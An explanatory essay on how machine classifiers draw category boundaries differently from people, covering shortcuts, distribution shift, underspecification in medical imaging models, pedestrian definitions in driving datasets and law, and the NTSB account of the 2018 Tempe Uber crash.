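# How machine categories differ from human ones, and what this means for pedestrian detection and medical diagnosis

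## How machines and people sort things into categories

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers tag holiday pictures and grade retinal scans, and closely related programs detect pedestrians in images from a car's cameras. Most of these programs are neural networks. Their developers collect examples that people have labelled and adjust the program until its answers match the labels, without ever writing down a rule for the category. The match can be nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. Even so, the program may draw the boundary of "pedestrian" or "malignant" in a different place than people do, and the difference may become apparent only in an unusual case.

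### From an image to a decision

Mathematically, a classifier is a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of all possible inputs and Y is the list of classes. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers (299 × 299 × 3), so each picture can be treated as a point in a space with 268,203 dimensions. The function assigns a class to every point in that space, which divides the space into regions. This division is the classifier's *partition*. It includes pictures that nobody has ever taken, so a classifier returns an answer for any input, however strange.

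Training sets the boundaries between regions. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Before training, the weights are typically random, so the regions are meaningless. A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels on the training examples, and gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many such changes move the boundaries until most training examples lie in the region that matches their label.

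Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that what a classifier learns depends on the choice of loss, the function that penalizes its mistakes. If all mistakes are penalized equally, the best possible classifier picks the most probable class for each input, and mistaking a leopard for a cheetah is penalized as heavily as mistaking it for an elephant. The loss determines this ideal classifier's answers only for inputs that can occur in the data. For other inputs, the network extrapolates.

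Most classifiers compute a score for each class before choosing one, and developers often treat the score as an estimated probability. Suppose a network gives a skin lesion 0.3 for "malignant" and 0.7 for "benign". Picking the most probable class yields "benign", but few doctors would send the patient home with a 30% chance of cancer. Developers can therefore set a *threshold*, a score above which the program reports the disease. They can change the threshold, and so move the boundary between the categories, without retraining the network. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, reporting is worthwhile when the probability of disease, p, exceeds 0.1, because 9 × p is then greater than 1 − p. This calculation requires a *calibrated* classifier, one whose scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 lesions with a score of 0.3 turn out to be malignant.

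A *detector* has to find things as well as name them. For each object it reports a location (usually a rectangle), a class and a score. Researchers grade a detector by comparing its rectangles with ones that people drew, typically dividing the area two rectangles share by the total area they cover. A common pass mark is 0.5, which is the result for two equal rectangles when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A detector can also miss an object entirely, which leaves no wrong label for anyone to notice.

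### What human concepts contain

In the classical theory, which dates back to antiquity, a concept is a definition. The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes such a definition as a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for belonging to the concept's *extension*, which is everything that falls under the concept. The concept's *intension* is the set of properties that make a thing fall under it. One can convey an extension by pointing to its members, as Freiesleben does for "metro" with all the metro systems on earth, but stating an intension requires other concepts.

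Philosophers have found few uncontested definitions of this kind. Ludwig Wittgenstein's counterexample was the concept of a game, which Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, illustrates with football, Go and Tetris. No property unites all games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch took up a similar idea in experiments in the 1970s. Work in this tradition found that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) points out that the classical theory does nothing to explain these results, since apples and plums satisfy any definition of fruit equally well.

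Prototype theory explains human categories by distance. It describes each thing by its values on n properties and defines the distance between two things a and b as the sum of wᵢ × |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)| over all the properties, where the weight wᵢ is how much property i matters. A thing belongs to the category whose central case, or prototype, is nearest. A neural network similarly places its inputs in a space and sorts them by position. But psychologists choose the properties in advance, while a network's dimensions emerge from training and, as Otsuka notes, usually have no specific meaning.

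People know more about a category than how similar its members are. Most adults and even children say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. According to knowledge-based theories, they answer this way because they have a rudimentary understanding of biology, in which an animal's appearance is only evidence of what it is. People similarly use what they know about the uses of man-made things to categorize them. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins gives the example of a coffee mug. People judge it similar to a glass of water despite the difference in appearance and store it with other drinkware, but they sort it by shape and size when packing a moving box. A network being trained to label cats and elephants needs to learn only the visual patterns that lead to the correct label. Its loss does not take into account how the animals live or how they relate to each other.

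According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate among these theories of how concepts are structured remains unsettled. Some philosophers now hold that people have several structures for one category, such as a prototype for quick judgements and a body of theory for considered ones. This makes "the human concept" a less definite standard than it sounds, because a machine could match people's quick judgements but not the ones they would reach on reflection.

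### What counts as a divergence

Training labels give examples of a category, such as pictures marked "sweater" or "shoe", but not the criteria for belonging to it. Freiesleben lists the kinds of feature a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes: the shape of the object, cues that people also use (such as shoelaces), a typical texture that people ignore, or a colour or background that happened to accompany one class in the data. Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all of them, partly on the evidence of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model's answer changes though people see no relevant change.

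A *divergence* is a systematic difference between a machine's partition and the human concept behind its labels. The difference is systematic if some describable property of the inputs predicts the mistakes. For example, a classifier that fails on cows whenever they stand on sand diverges from the concept "cow". If it fails on scattered, grainy pictures but gets the next frame right, and the failures have only their difficulty in common, the errors are random.

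People sometimes disagree with one another. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona asked between three and ten crowd workers to draw boxes around the wild animals in each picture. Some workers drew more precise boxes than others, so the researchers used a lenient standard of overlap. When competent labellers disagree, the human concept has no settled boundary for a machine to depart from, so it is fairer to compare the machine with the spread of human answers.

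People who agree on what a category means may still act differently because their values differ. One clinic may biopsy every lesion that a network scores above 0.1, while another clinic using the same network sets the threshold at 0.4. Both can mean the same thing by "malignant" but weigh missed cancers against false alarms differently. Robbins similarly distinguishes representational alignment, which concerns whether a machine organises information as people do, from value alignment, which concerns whether it pursues the goals that people intend.

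### A cow on the beach

Beery and colleagues illustrate the problem by running photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, the closest label it gave was "mammal".

Three pictures are too few to establish what rule the service followed, but a simple one could explain the result. If every cow in a training set stood on grass and none of the other pictures contained an animal, a classifier could get a perfect score with the category "animal shape on grass".

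| Input | In the training set? | "Cow" | "Animal shape on grass" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agree |
| Empty meadow | Yes | No | No | Agree |
| Empty beach | Yes | No | No | Agree |
| Cow on a beach | No | Yes | No | Part (miss) |
| Cow on a concrete barn floor | No | Yes | No | Part (miss) |
| Sheep in a pasture | No | No | Yes | Part (false alarm) |
| Life-size plastic cow on a lawn | No | No | Yes | Part (false alarm) |

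The two categories cover the same examples in the training set, and more pictures of cows in pastures and of empty beaches would not distinguish them. Elsewhere, the classifier misses some cows and labels some other things as cows. A tester who collects only pictures of cows in odd places will find the misses but overlook the false alarms. The plastic cow would also fool a classifier that ignored the grass and relied on shape alone, because it looks like a cow without being one, much as the altered dog looks like a raccoon without being one.

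Such a failure requires a *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one with images from camera traps, fixed cameras in the wild that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a classifier on 13,553 images from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on other images from those places and on images from nine new places in the same region. The error rate was 19 percent at the familiar places and 41 percent at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the rates to 8 and 20 percent, so the background accounts for many of the errors but not for the whole gap. The species were the same at old and new places and appeared in a similar mix, so the mix probably does not explain the gap either. Adding more training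 pictures from the original places did not help much. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new places was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them.

The ability to find an animal declined less in new places than the ability to name it. The detectors' scores in the study fell only from about 77 to 71 on a standard 100-point measure of detection quality. However, when the threshold was low enough to find 95 percent of the animals, about 99 of every 100 reported boxes were false alarms. These figures describe the networks of 2018, but researchers still use the data to test how models handle geographical shift, most recently in *WildIng* (2026).

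People may not object to an AI using a rule like "animal shape on grass", even when they see evidence of it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 participants a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each judgement came with five images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared the background of the original picture, the background had presumably influenced the judgement. An instruction video had warned participants that if the images are too similar, the AI may not cope with other images. Participants still rated the AI about equally whether the backgrounds matched (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Forty of them showed no clear preference, 14 preferred matching backgrounds and five preferred varied ones. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, so professional testers might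 do better.

### Why finite data leave the partition open

The tie between "cow" and "animal shape on grass" is one case of a general result, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves by counting. With n possible inputs, k classes and m labelled examples, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with all the examples, because each of the n − m remaining inputs can take any of the k classes. For each remaining input, equal numbers of these functions choose each class. The camera-trap classifier had 13,553 examples, while there are 256²⁶⁸²⁰³ possible colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Nearly all of those images are visual noise, but the ones that look like photographs still vastly outnumber any training set.

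A small example from the same paper shows how a learner chooses among these functions. The task is to learn a function from the whole numbers 0–18 to the same numbers, given that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. Most people guess that every number goes to itself, so that 0 goes to 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. Preferring the first rule reflects an *inductive bias*, a preference among hypotheses that does not come from the data. Experience with earlier problems cannot supply this bias from scratch, because generalising from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem in which many hypotheses fit the data.

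The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the difficulty its best-known form in the mid-twentieth century. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since speakers who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, green otherwise) would have to mention a time to define "green".

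Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply the riddle to image classifiers, using a variant in which grue things actually change colour in 2030. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rules "cat" and "cat if the pixel is red, dog if it is yellow" both fit the training data, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. They propose *sparsity*, a preference for rules that depend on as few features as possible, which counts against both "grue" and the rule about the pixel. They prove that, given enough training examples, a sparse rule that fits them will also do well on new data, as long as the new data resemble the old in the features that the learned rule and the true rule use, even if all other features change.

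That condition is hard to meet in the cow example. A rule that depends only on grass is just as sparse as one that depends only on the shape of a cow, and the theorem does not guarantee that the grass rule will still work once the cows move to the beach. Sparsity is better at ruling out unnecessary additions to the right feature than at ruling out the wrong feature. People may favour "green" over "grue" because of their history. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that the similarity among green things is salient to people because recognising it was useful to their ancestors. A network's biases come instead from its architecture, training procedure and starting weights, and it would be a coincidence if they always led to the same categories as people's.

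### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a large team mostly at Google, showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this freedom has practical consequences. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Training on the imaginary cow pictures is underspecified in this sense. They distinguish this from cases where a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label without making it true, raises the test score, as a doctor's pen mark beside a suspicious mole can. Identically trained networks should all acquire the same flaw from a shortcut, but when training is underspecified their flaws differ, and the ordinary test doesn't show which network has which flaw.

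Their clearest medical case concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The team trained ten networks on retinal photographs from the United States and India, using the same data, design and procedure for each. Only the random starting values at the last stage of training differed. The team then ran a *stress test*, an evaluation on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness, using photographs from a type of camera that was not used in training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a diseased eye receives a higher score than a healthy one. AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). For two of the networks, the team also compared scores with actual frequencies of disease. The two networks were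 calibrated almost identically on each of the four familiar cameras but very differently on the fifth. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore refer quite different numbers of patients depending on which of the two networks it used, even with the same threshold.

A companion experiment with ten skin-condition classifiers is less conclusive. Accuracy varied more between networks on some skin types than it did overall, but the difference was statistically significant for only one type (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues tested four types, so this is weak evidence, and they present the results as exploratory.

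Later work suggests that the size of the problem depends on the model. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), retraining from different random seeds barely changed the average AUC of two chest X-ray models (a standard deviation of at most 0.001), while that of a third varied by 0.014. *MVC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar spread for calibration in medical models that combine images and text. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the calibration error ranged from 0.25 to 2.49, depending on the model. The X-ray comparison used a standard test set, so it probably understates how much results would vary between seeds at a new hospital or with a new scanner.

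How a model is trained also affects which images it treats as similar. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared which chest X-rays different networks place close together. Two networks trained on diagnostic labels, differing only in their random seed, shared just 6 to 10 percent of each image's nearest neighbours. For networks trained with other objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, the figure was 41 to 80 percent. This fits the idea that labels fix a few boundaries between categories but constrain little else about how images are arranged. The diagnoses need not differ as much, however, because a linear mapping between two models' internal representations was enough to transfer classifiers for 14 chest findings with almost no loss of AUC.

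In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often similarly accurate networks give different diagnoses. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In nearly every group, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy among the 50. Yet the share of ordinary test images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2 percent for one network design on blood cells to 50 percent for another on breast ultrasound. Unanimity among 50 is a strict standard, and two networks picked at random would disagree far less often. Larger networks disagreed less where they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.1 percent and the share of unanimous cases rose by about 13 percentage points, while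 on chest X-rays neither changed much.

Lockfisch and colleagues recommend using several networks together and passing a case to a human expert when the networks disagree. This catches answers that depend on the random seed, but not images that all 50 networks misclassify in the same way. Lockfisch and colleagues also found such images in their data, and attribute the errors to a bias common to the models.

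## Who counts as a pedestrian

Networks trained on the same data learn from the same labels, including any odd choices in them. Before labelling begins, someone has to write a *taxonomy*, a list of classes with definitions, and decide, for example, whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian. A network that reproduces the labels perfectly also reproduces that decision, so some of the difference between machine and human categories exists before training starts.

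### How wheelchair users dropped out of a class

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of nuScenes, one of the most widely used datasets for automated driving. The dataset consists of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Labellers drew a box around each object for every half second of recording and gave it one of 23 classes. Seven of the classes have full names that begin with "human.pedestrian".

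*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2020) cut the 23 classes to ten for a public detection contest by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. The table shows what happened to the seven pedestrian classes, with counts from a summary called *data card nuScenes*.

| Class in the full dataset | Boxes | Class in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
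| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | None |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
| Personal mobility device, such as a scooter | 395 | None |

Rarity alone does not explain why wheelchair users were left out. Children, construction workers and police officers also had fewer than 10,000 boxes, and they stayed in the contest only because the researchers merged them with adults. Wheelchair users could have been merged too. The researchers probably left them out because a person in a wheelchair looks different from a person on foot, which matters when comparing detection methods. But a detector in this contest gets no credit for finding a wheelchair user, and it cannot learn to find one from the ten class labels.

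The full labels are still available to developers, but all 503 boxes could come from about 25 people, since someone who stays in view for ten seconds accounts for about 20 boxes.

It is harder to check how labellers applied the definitions. According to Fong and colleagues, the company Scale AI labelled nuScenes with several rounds of undocumented quality control, and labelling companies typically keep such procedures private. The nuScenes team also ran its own checks, which included reviewing the class of every object and watching videos of the labelled scenes, where it found several missing boxes.

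### Seven hard cases

Other datasets define pedestrians differently. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) sorts people by how they move. A "person" is anyone who would mainly use their legs to get around, including someone who is sitting, pushing a bicycle or standing next to one with both legs on the same side. A "rider" relies on a device such as a motorcycle, horse, skateboard or wheelchair. *InfraParis* (2023) has a similar rule and defines a rider as a human who uses a device to travel, which includes a wheelchair user. Only its "person" class has boxes for training and testing detectors, so a wheelchair user would have no box.

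The sensor can also affect a definition. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a lidar dataset, defines a "bicyclist" as anyone riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one, because a single lidar scan has too few points to separate a rider from the bicycle. The woman whom an automated test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was pushing a bicycle, so she would be a person in Cityscapes and a bicyclist in SemanticKITTI.

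More recent taxonomies haven't settled who counts as a pedestrian. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot and groups electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways as a class of vehicle. Waymo's detailed class list for its Open Dataset includes pedestrians, bicyclists and motorcyclists but has no class for wheelchairs or scooters, so their users have to go into another class.

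Traffic law groups people mainly by the rules that apply to them. Section 467 of California's Vehicle Code defines a pedestrian as a person who is on foot or uses a human-powered conveyance, such as a kick scooter, other than a bicycle. It also includes people who use a powered wheelchair because of a disability. Germany's road traffic code, the StVO, has no general definition of a pedestrian, but section 24 applies the pedestrian rules to people with hand-propelled wheelchairs, kick scooters, children's bicycles and inline skates. It also allows powered wheelchairs, at walking pace, wherever people may walk. Electric scooters have separate rules in both places.

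The next table also includes two datasets made specifically for finding people. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) provides new boxes around the people in 5,000 Cityscapes images, and *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) labels more than 238,000 people in 31 European cities. "Unscored" means that reporting the object does not affect a detector's score.

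| Case | In the datasets | In German and Californian traffic law |
|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Person in Cityscapes, bicyclist in *SemanticKITTI* | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | Rider in Cityscapes and EuroCity Persons, no class in the *nuScenes* contest | Pedestrian, with special rules for powered wheelchairs |
| Child on a kick scooter | Rider in Cityscapes, no class in the *nuScenes* contest | Pedestrian rules apply |
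| Person lying in the road | Person in Cityscapes, unscored in CityPersons and EuroCity Persons | Drivers must avoid harming them, whatever their class |
| Police officer directing traffic | Pedestrian in the *nuScenes* contest | Drivers must obey the officer's signals |
| Mannequin | Unscored in CityPersons | Not a person |
| Person on a poster | Unscored in CityPersons, a false alarm in EuroCity Persons | Not a person |

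The law and the datasets differ most clearly in how they classify wheelchair users. Cityscapes separates people by how they move, while the law separates them more by where they travel and what drivers owe them. A user of a simulation standard raised the same issue in *Categorization of wheelchairs* (2019), an entry in the issue tracker of ASAM, which publishes standards for vehicle testing. The user asked whether the standard treated wheelchairs as pedestrians because of how they move or because they use pavements and crossings. The entry was closed as "won't fix" two months later.

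A car that recognises a police officer only as a pedestrian will try not to hit them, but the label gives it no cue to check for hand signals, which in Germany take precedence over traffic lights. The full nuScenes dataset has a separate class for police officers, but this helps only partly because the class also includes officers who aren't directing traffic.

### People who do not affect the score

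A detector's test result depends on each labelled object's class and on how the scoring treats that object. Missing a target lowers the score, and reporting a background object as a pedestrian counts as a false alarm. Researchers can also choose to ignore an object, so that neither detecting nor missing it affects the score.

CityPersons counts people as pedestrians only if they are walking, running or standing, which describes 83 percent of the people in the dataset. Riders account for 10 percent and sitting people for 5 percent, and the rest are people in unusual postures. The method for drawing boxes also assumes an upright body. The labeller draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and a program turns it into a box whose width is 0.41 times its height. Such a box wouldn't fit someone lying across a lane, who is much wider than they are tall. Sitting people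 and people in unusual postures therefore have boxes around their visible parts only, and the evaluation ignores them.

Zhang and colleagues also kept these people out of the background examples in training, so their detectors never learned that a sitting person is not a pedestrian. A detector may well recognise some people on the ground because they resemble standing people. But a detector that misses all of them gets the same score as one that finds them all, so a developer who chooses by score has no reason to prefer the one that finds them.

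nuScenes handles posture better. As Metwaly, Kim and colleagues (2021) show in *CAR*, it records whether a person is moving, standing, or sitting or lying down as an *attribute*, an extra label in addition to the class. A person who lies down remains a pedestrian. In nuImages, a companion dataset of 93,000 pictures, 16,378 pedestrians (9.9 percent) are sitting or lying. That is enough to measure performance on the group as a whole, but the label does not separate someone on a bench from someone who has collapsed in the road.

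Posters raise the opposite question, whether to penalise a detector for reporting a person who isn't there. Braun and colleagues do, because of the intended application, and posters and reflections were among the main sources of false alarms for their best detector. CityPersons ignores such reports when scoring. A detector that takes every poster for a pedestrian could therefore do badly on Braun and colleagues' dataset but well on CityPersons, even though a car that brakes for posters is a nuisance and may get hit from behind.

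Labellers do not always follow their own rules. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found that labellers of EuroCity Persons had marked some reflections on cars and figures on posters as distant groups of people. Such cases are probably rare, because Braun and colleagues had asked for missed objects and imaginary objects each to number no more than 1 percent of the labels. They still matter to a developer who wants to know how a detector handles posters.

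### Deriving classes from a driver's duties

Most of these taxonomies start from what is visible in a street, but Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, start from what a driver must do. They argue that a car needs to distinguish two objects if the law requires different behaviour towards them. Their method adds legal, safety and perceptual categories to a single tree in three steps.

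The first step is to go through a traffic code, in this case the arbitrarily chosen StVO, and list every duty of an ordinary car along with the objects it involves. For example, one rule requires vehicles to let pedestrians cross at pedestrian crossings. "Pedestrian" therefore gets the duty to let them cross, while "carriageway" gets only the duty to perceive it, because the car must know where the carriageway is to follow the rule. Some duties are implicit, such as avoiding collisions with harmful objects.

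Each object then has a set of duties, which can be written D(object). A bus is a vehicle, so D(bus) includes everything in D(vehicle). If two objects have exactly the same set, the law gives no reason to tell them apart, and Mori and colleagues merge them. A simplified example shows how the remaining sets form a tree:

- D(carriageway) = {perceive}
- D(obstacle) = {perceive, avoid collision}
- D(pedestrian) = {perceive, avoid collision, let cross}

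The root is the empty set, which represents objects that no rule concerns. Mori and colleagues add the other sets in order of size and attach each one below the largest set it contains, so "pedestrian" goes below "obstacle" and "obstacle" below "carriageway". When several sets qualify and none contains another, they compare the duties by which the candidates differ from the new set and look up the penalties for violating those duties in Germany's catalogue of traffic fines.

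Applying this to the whole code produces 39 legal categories on seven levels, including the one for objects without any rule. About half are for things a car cannot collide with, such as types of location. For instance, a car has to detect whether it is in a built-up area because the speed limit depends on it.

The second step adds distinctions based on how likely or harmful a collision would be. Mori and colleagues separate vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from people in vehicles with crush zones. They use size and rigidity to separate obstacles that could injure a car's passengers from ones that probably would not. They also distinguish objects that may move erratically, such as animals and children. This step adds only six categories because the legal duties already reflect many of the differences.

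The third step makes the categories usable for labellers and cameras. A tree and a wall can involve the same duties, but nobody would expect them to look alike. Mori and colleagues therefore add 55 more specific categories named in the code and 25 from existing datasets. (Their discussion gives totals of 49 legal and safety categories and 100 perceptual ones, which do not match the 45 and 80 in their results.)

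Mori and colleagues found limited agreement between their categories and those of the datasets. Of the datasets they considered, nuScenes had the most classes for detection, with 23, and the largest list for labelling every pixel had 66. Having fewer classes than Mori and colleagues does not in itself show that the datasets are unsafe. Many of the extra categories are places, which a car can look up on a map, and they did not test whether a car drives better with their classes. They acknowledge that their results rest on argument and need validation. They also applied the method to only one country's law and left out the different types of traffic signs, which could add hundreds of categories.

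Some researchers measure how bad a mistake is by the distance between two classes in a tree. That distance is the same in both directions, but Mori and colleagues point out that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child. In the first case a car might brake too little and hit the child, while in the second it brakes harder than necessary. A table of costs can express this by giving each pair of true class and reported class its own number, so that cost(child, dog) is greater than cost(dog, child).

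A car that can't tell which of two categories applies can safely assume the one with more duties only if those duties include everything the other requires, and in most cases they don't. Mori and colleagues found four places in the legal tree where such a cautious assumption might work. They rejected two because a wrong guess about a motorway or a built-up area leads to a badly wrong speed. They conclude that for most other confusions between legal categories, the car would break a rule whichever way it guessed.

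The method handles some of the hard cases well. At a German pedestrian crossing, drivers must let both wheelchair users and people on foot cross, so a list of classes based on duties cannot leave wheelchair users out. The method handles the police officer and the person lying in the road less well, because Mori and colleagues exclude relations between objects and attributes that change over time, such as whether someone is directing traffic or lying down.

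### Whether "pedestrian" has one meaning

If lawyers, engineers and labellers mean different things by "pedestrian", there may be no human concept for a machine to diverge from. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for programs that track people in video, comes close to this view. It leaves sitting people, mannequins and reflections unscored because their classification "can vary depending on the viewer, the application at hand, or other factors".

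The taxonomies described here disagree about some cases, but all of them class an adult walking across the street as a pedestrian or person, and none classes a poster as a real person. A detector that misses people in dark coats is wrong under all of these definitions. The objection applies only to cases on which people disagree.

MOTChallenge also shows the danger of not having a standard independent of detectors. It counts people on bicycles and skateboards as targets, noting that pedestrian detectors typically find them, and does not score any artificial human figure that might trigger a detector. This is convenient for comparing tracking programs, which often start from a detector's output. But the more a definition follows what detectors already do, the less useful it is for finding their mistakes.

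Many of the remaining disputes go away once the purpose of the category is clear. For deciding whom a car must let cross, a wheelchair user belongs with people on foot. For predicting how someone will move in the next two seconds, wheelchair users may need their own class, because a wheelchair turns and accelerates differently. For estimating injuries, cyclists belong with pedestrians. The nuScenes team used a detector to find faces to blur for privacy. Fong and colleagues explain that the team preferred blurring too much to missing someone, so detecting a face on a poster was a harmless mistake.

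Whether a category is wrong for a given purpose is a matter of fact. The "pedestrian" class in the nuScenes contest is reasonable for comparing how well methods detect common objects. But it is wrong as a list of the people a car must stop for, because it leaves out wheelchair users. A detector could get a perfect score in the contest and still make the same mistake.

But a car has several purposes at once, and a single class per person cannot serve them all. Separate labels for posture, means of movement and role would serve more of them, but labellers would have more work and there would be fewer examples of each combination. A detector still could not make some legal distinctions, because they depend on facts that a camera cannot see. In California, the legal status of someone in a powered wheelchair depends partly on whether they have a disability. According to Transport Tasmania's *What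 is a personal mobility device (PMD)?*, an electric scooter is legally a PMD in the Australian state only if it weighs less than 45 kilograms and cannot go faster than 25 kilometres per hour. Human drivers can't see these facts either, but they don't need them to avoid hitting someone.

Appealing to purpose also does not settle whose purpose should come first. Mori and colleagues associate legal categories with regulators, safety categories with people in traffic and perceptual categories with developers. A minimum of 10,000 boxes per class suits developers, who need enough examples to train and compare their detectors. Wheelchair users would benefit more from a minimum that does not depend on how many of them happened to pass the recording cars.

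## What a wrong category does to a moving car

An automated car classifies objects partly to predict where they will go. A cyclist in a lane will probably continue along it, while a person on foot in the same lane is probably crossing. If the car chooses the wrong class, it may predict the wrong path and not brake when it should. The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street.

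### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents. Uber gave the investigators the data the car had recorded. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

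Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was heading north at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a dry street with working streetlights. The woman was walking from the median on the car's left towards the right side of the road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The table shows how the system classified her and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
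|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying in place and moving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
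| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. It had slowed a little by then because of a planned right turn at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

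Radar detected the woman when the car was still about 107 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

### How a class became a predicted path

Uber's system sorted the objects it tracked into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from a goal that depended on the class and from the object's *tracking history*, the positions where the system had previously detected it. The rules that mattered in Tempe were these:

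- **Vehicle or bicycle in a lane:** the goal was to travel along the lane with the traffic.
- **Pedestrian away from a crosswalk:** there was no explicit goal, but the system could predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity.
- **Other:** there was no goal. The system assumed that the object would stay in place and disregarded it unless it was already in the car's path.

Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after each change the system treated the woman as a new object that wasn't moving. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system used the goal for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would move along the left lane, although she was walking across it.

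By fitting a straight line through the positions it discarded, the system could have predicted almost four seconds before the crash when the woman would enter the car's lane, without classifying her. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb when radar first detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she had walked roughly another 3 metres by then. At that pace she would reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the system did find her partly in it.

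Those seconds greatly affected how hard the car had to brake. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring brake response time, stopping in time required a deceleration of about 3 m/s² if braking began 3.9 seconds before impact, about 4 m/s² at 2.5 seconds, and more than 8 m/s² at 1.2 seconds. Uber's software allowed up to 7 m/s².

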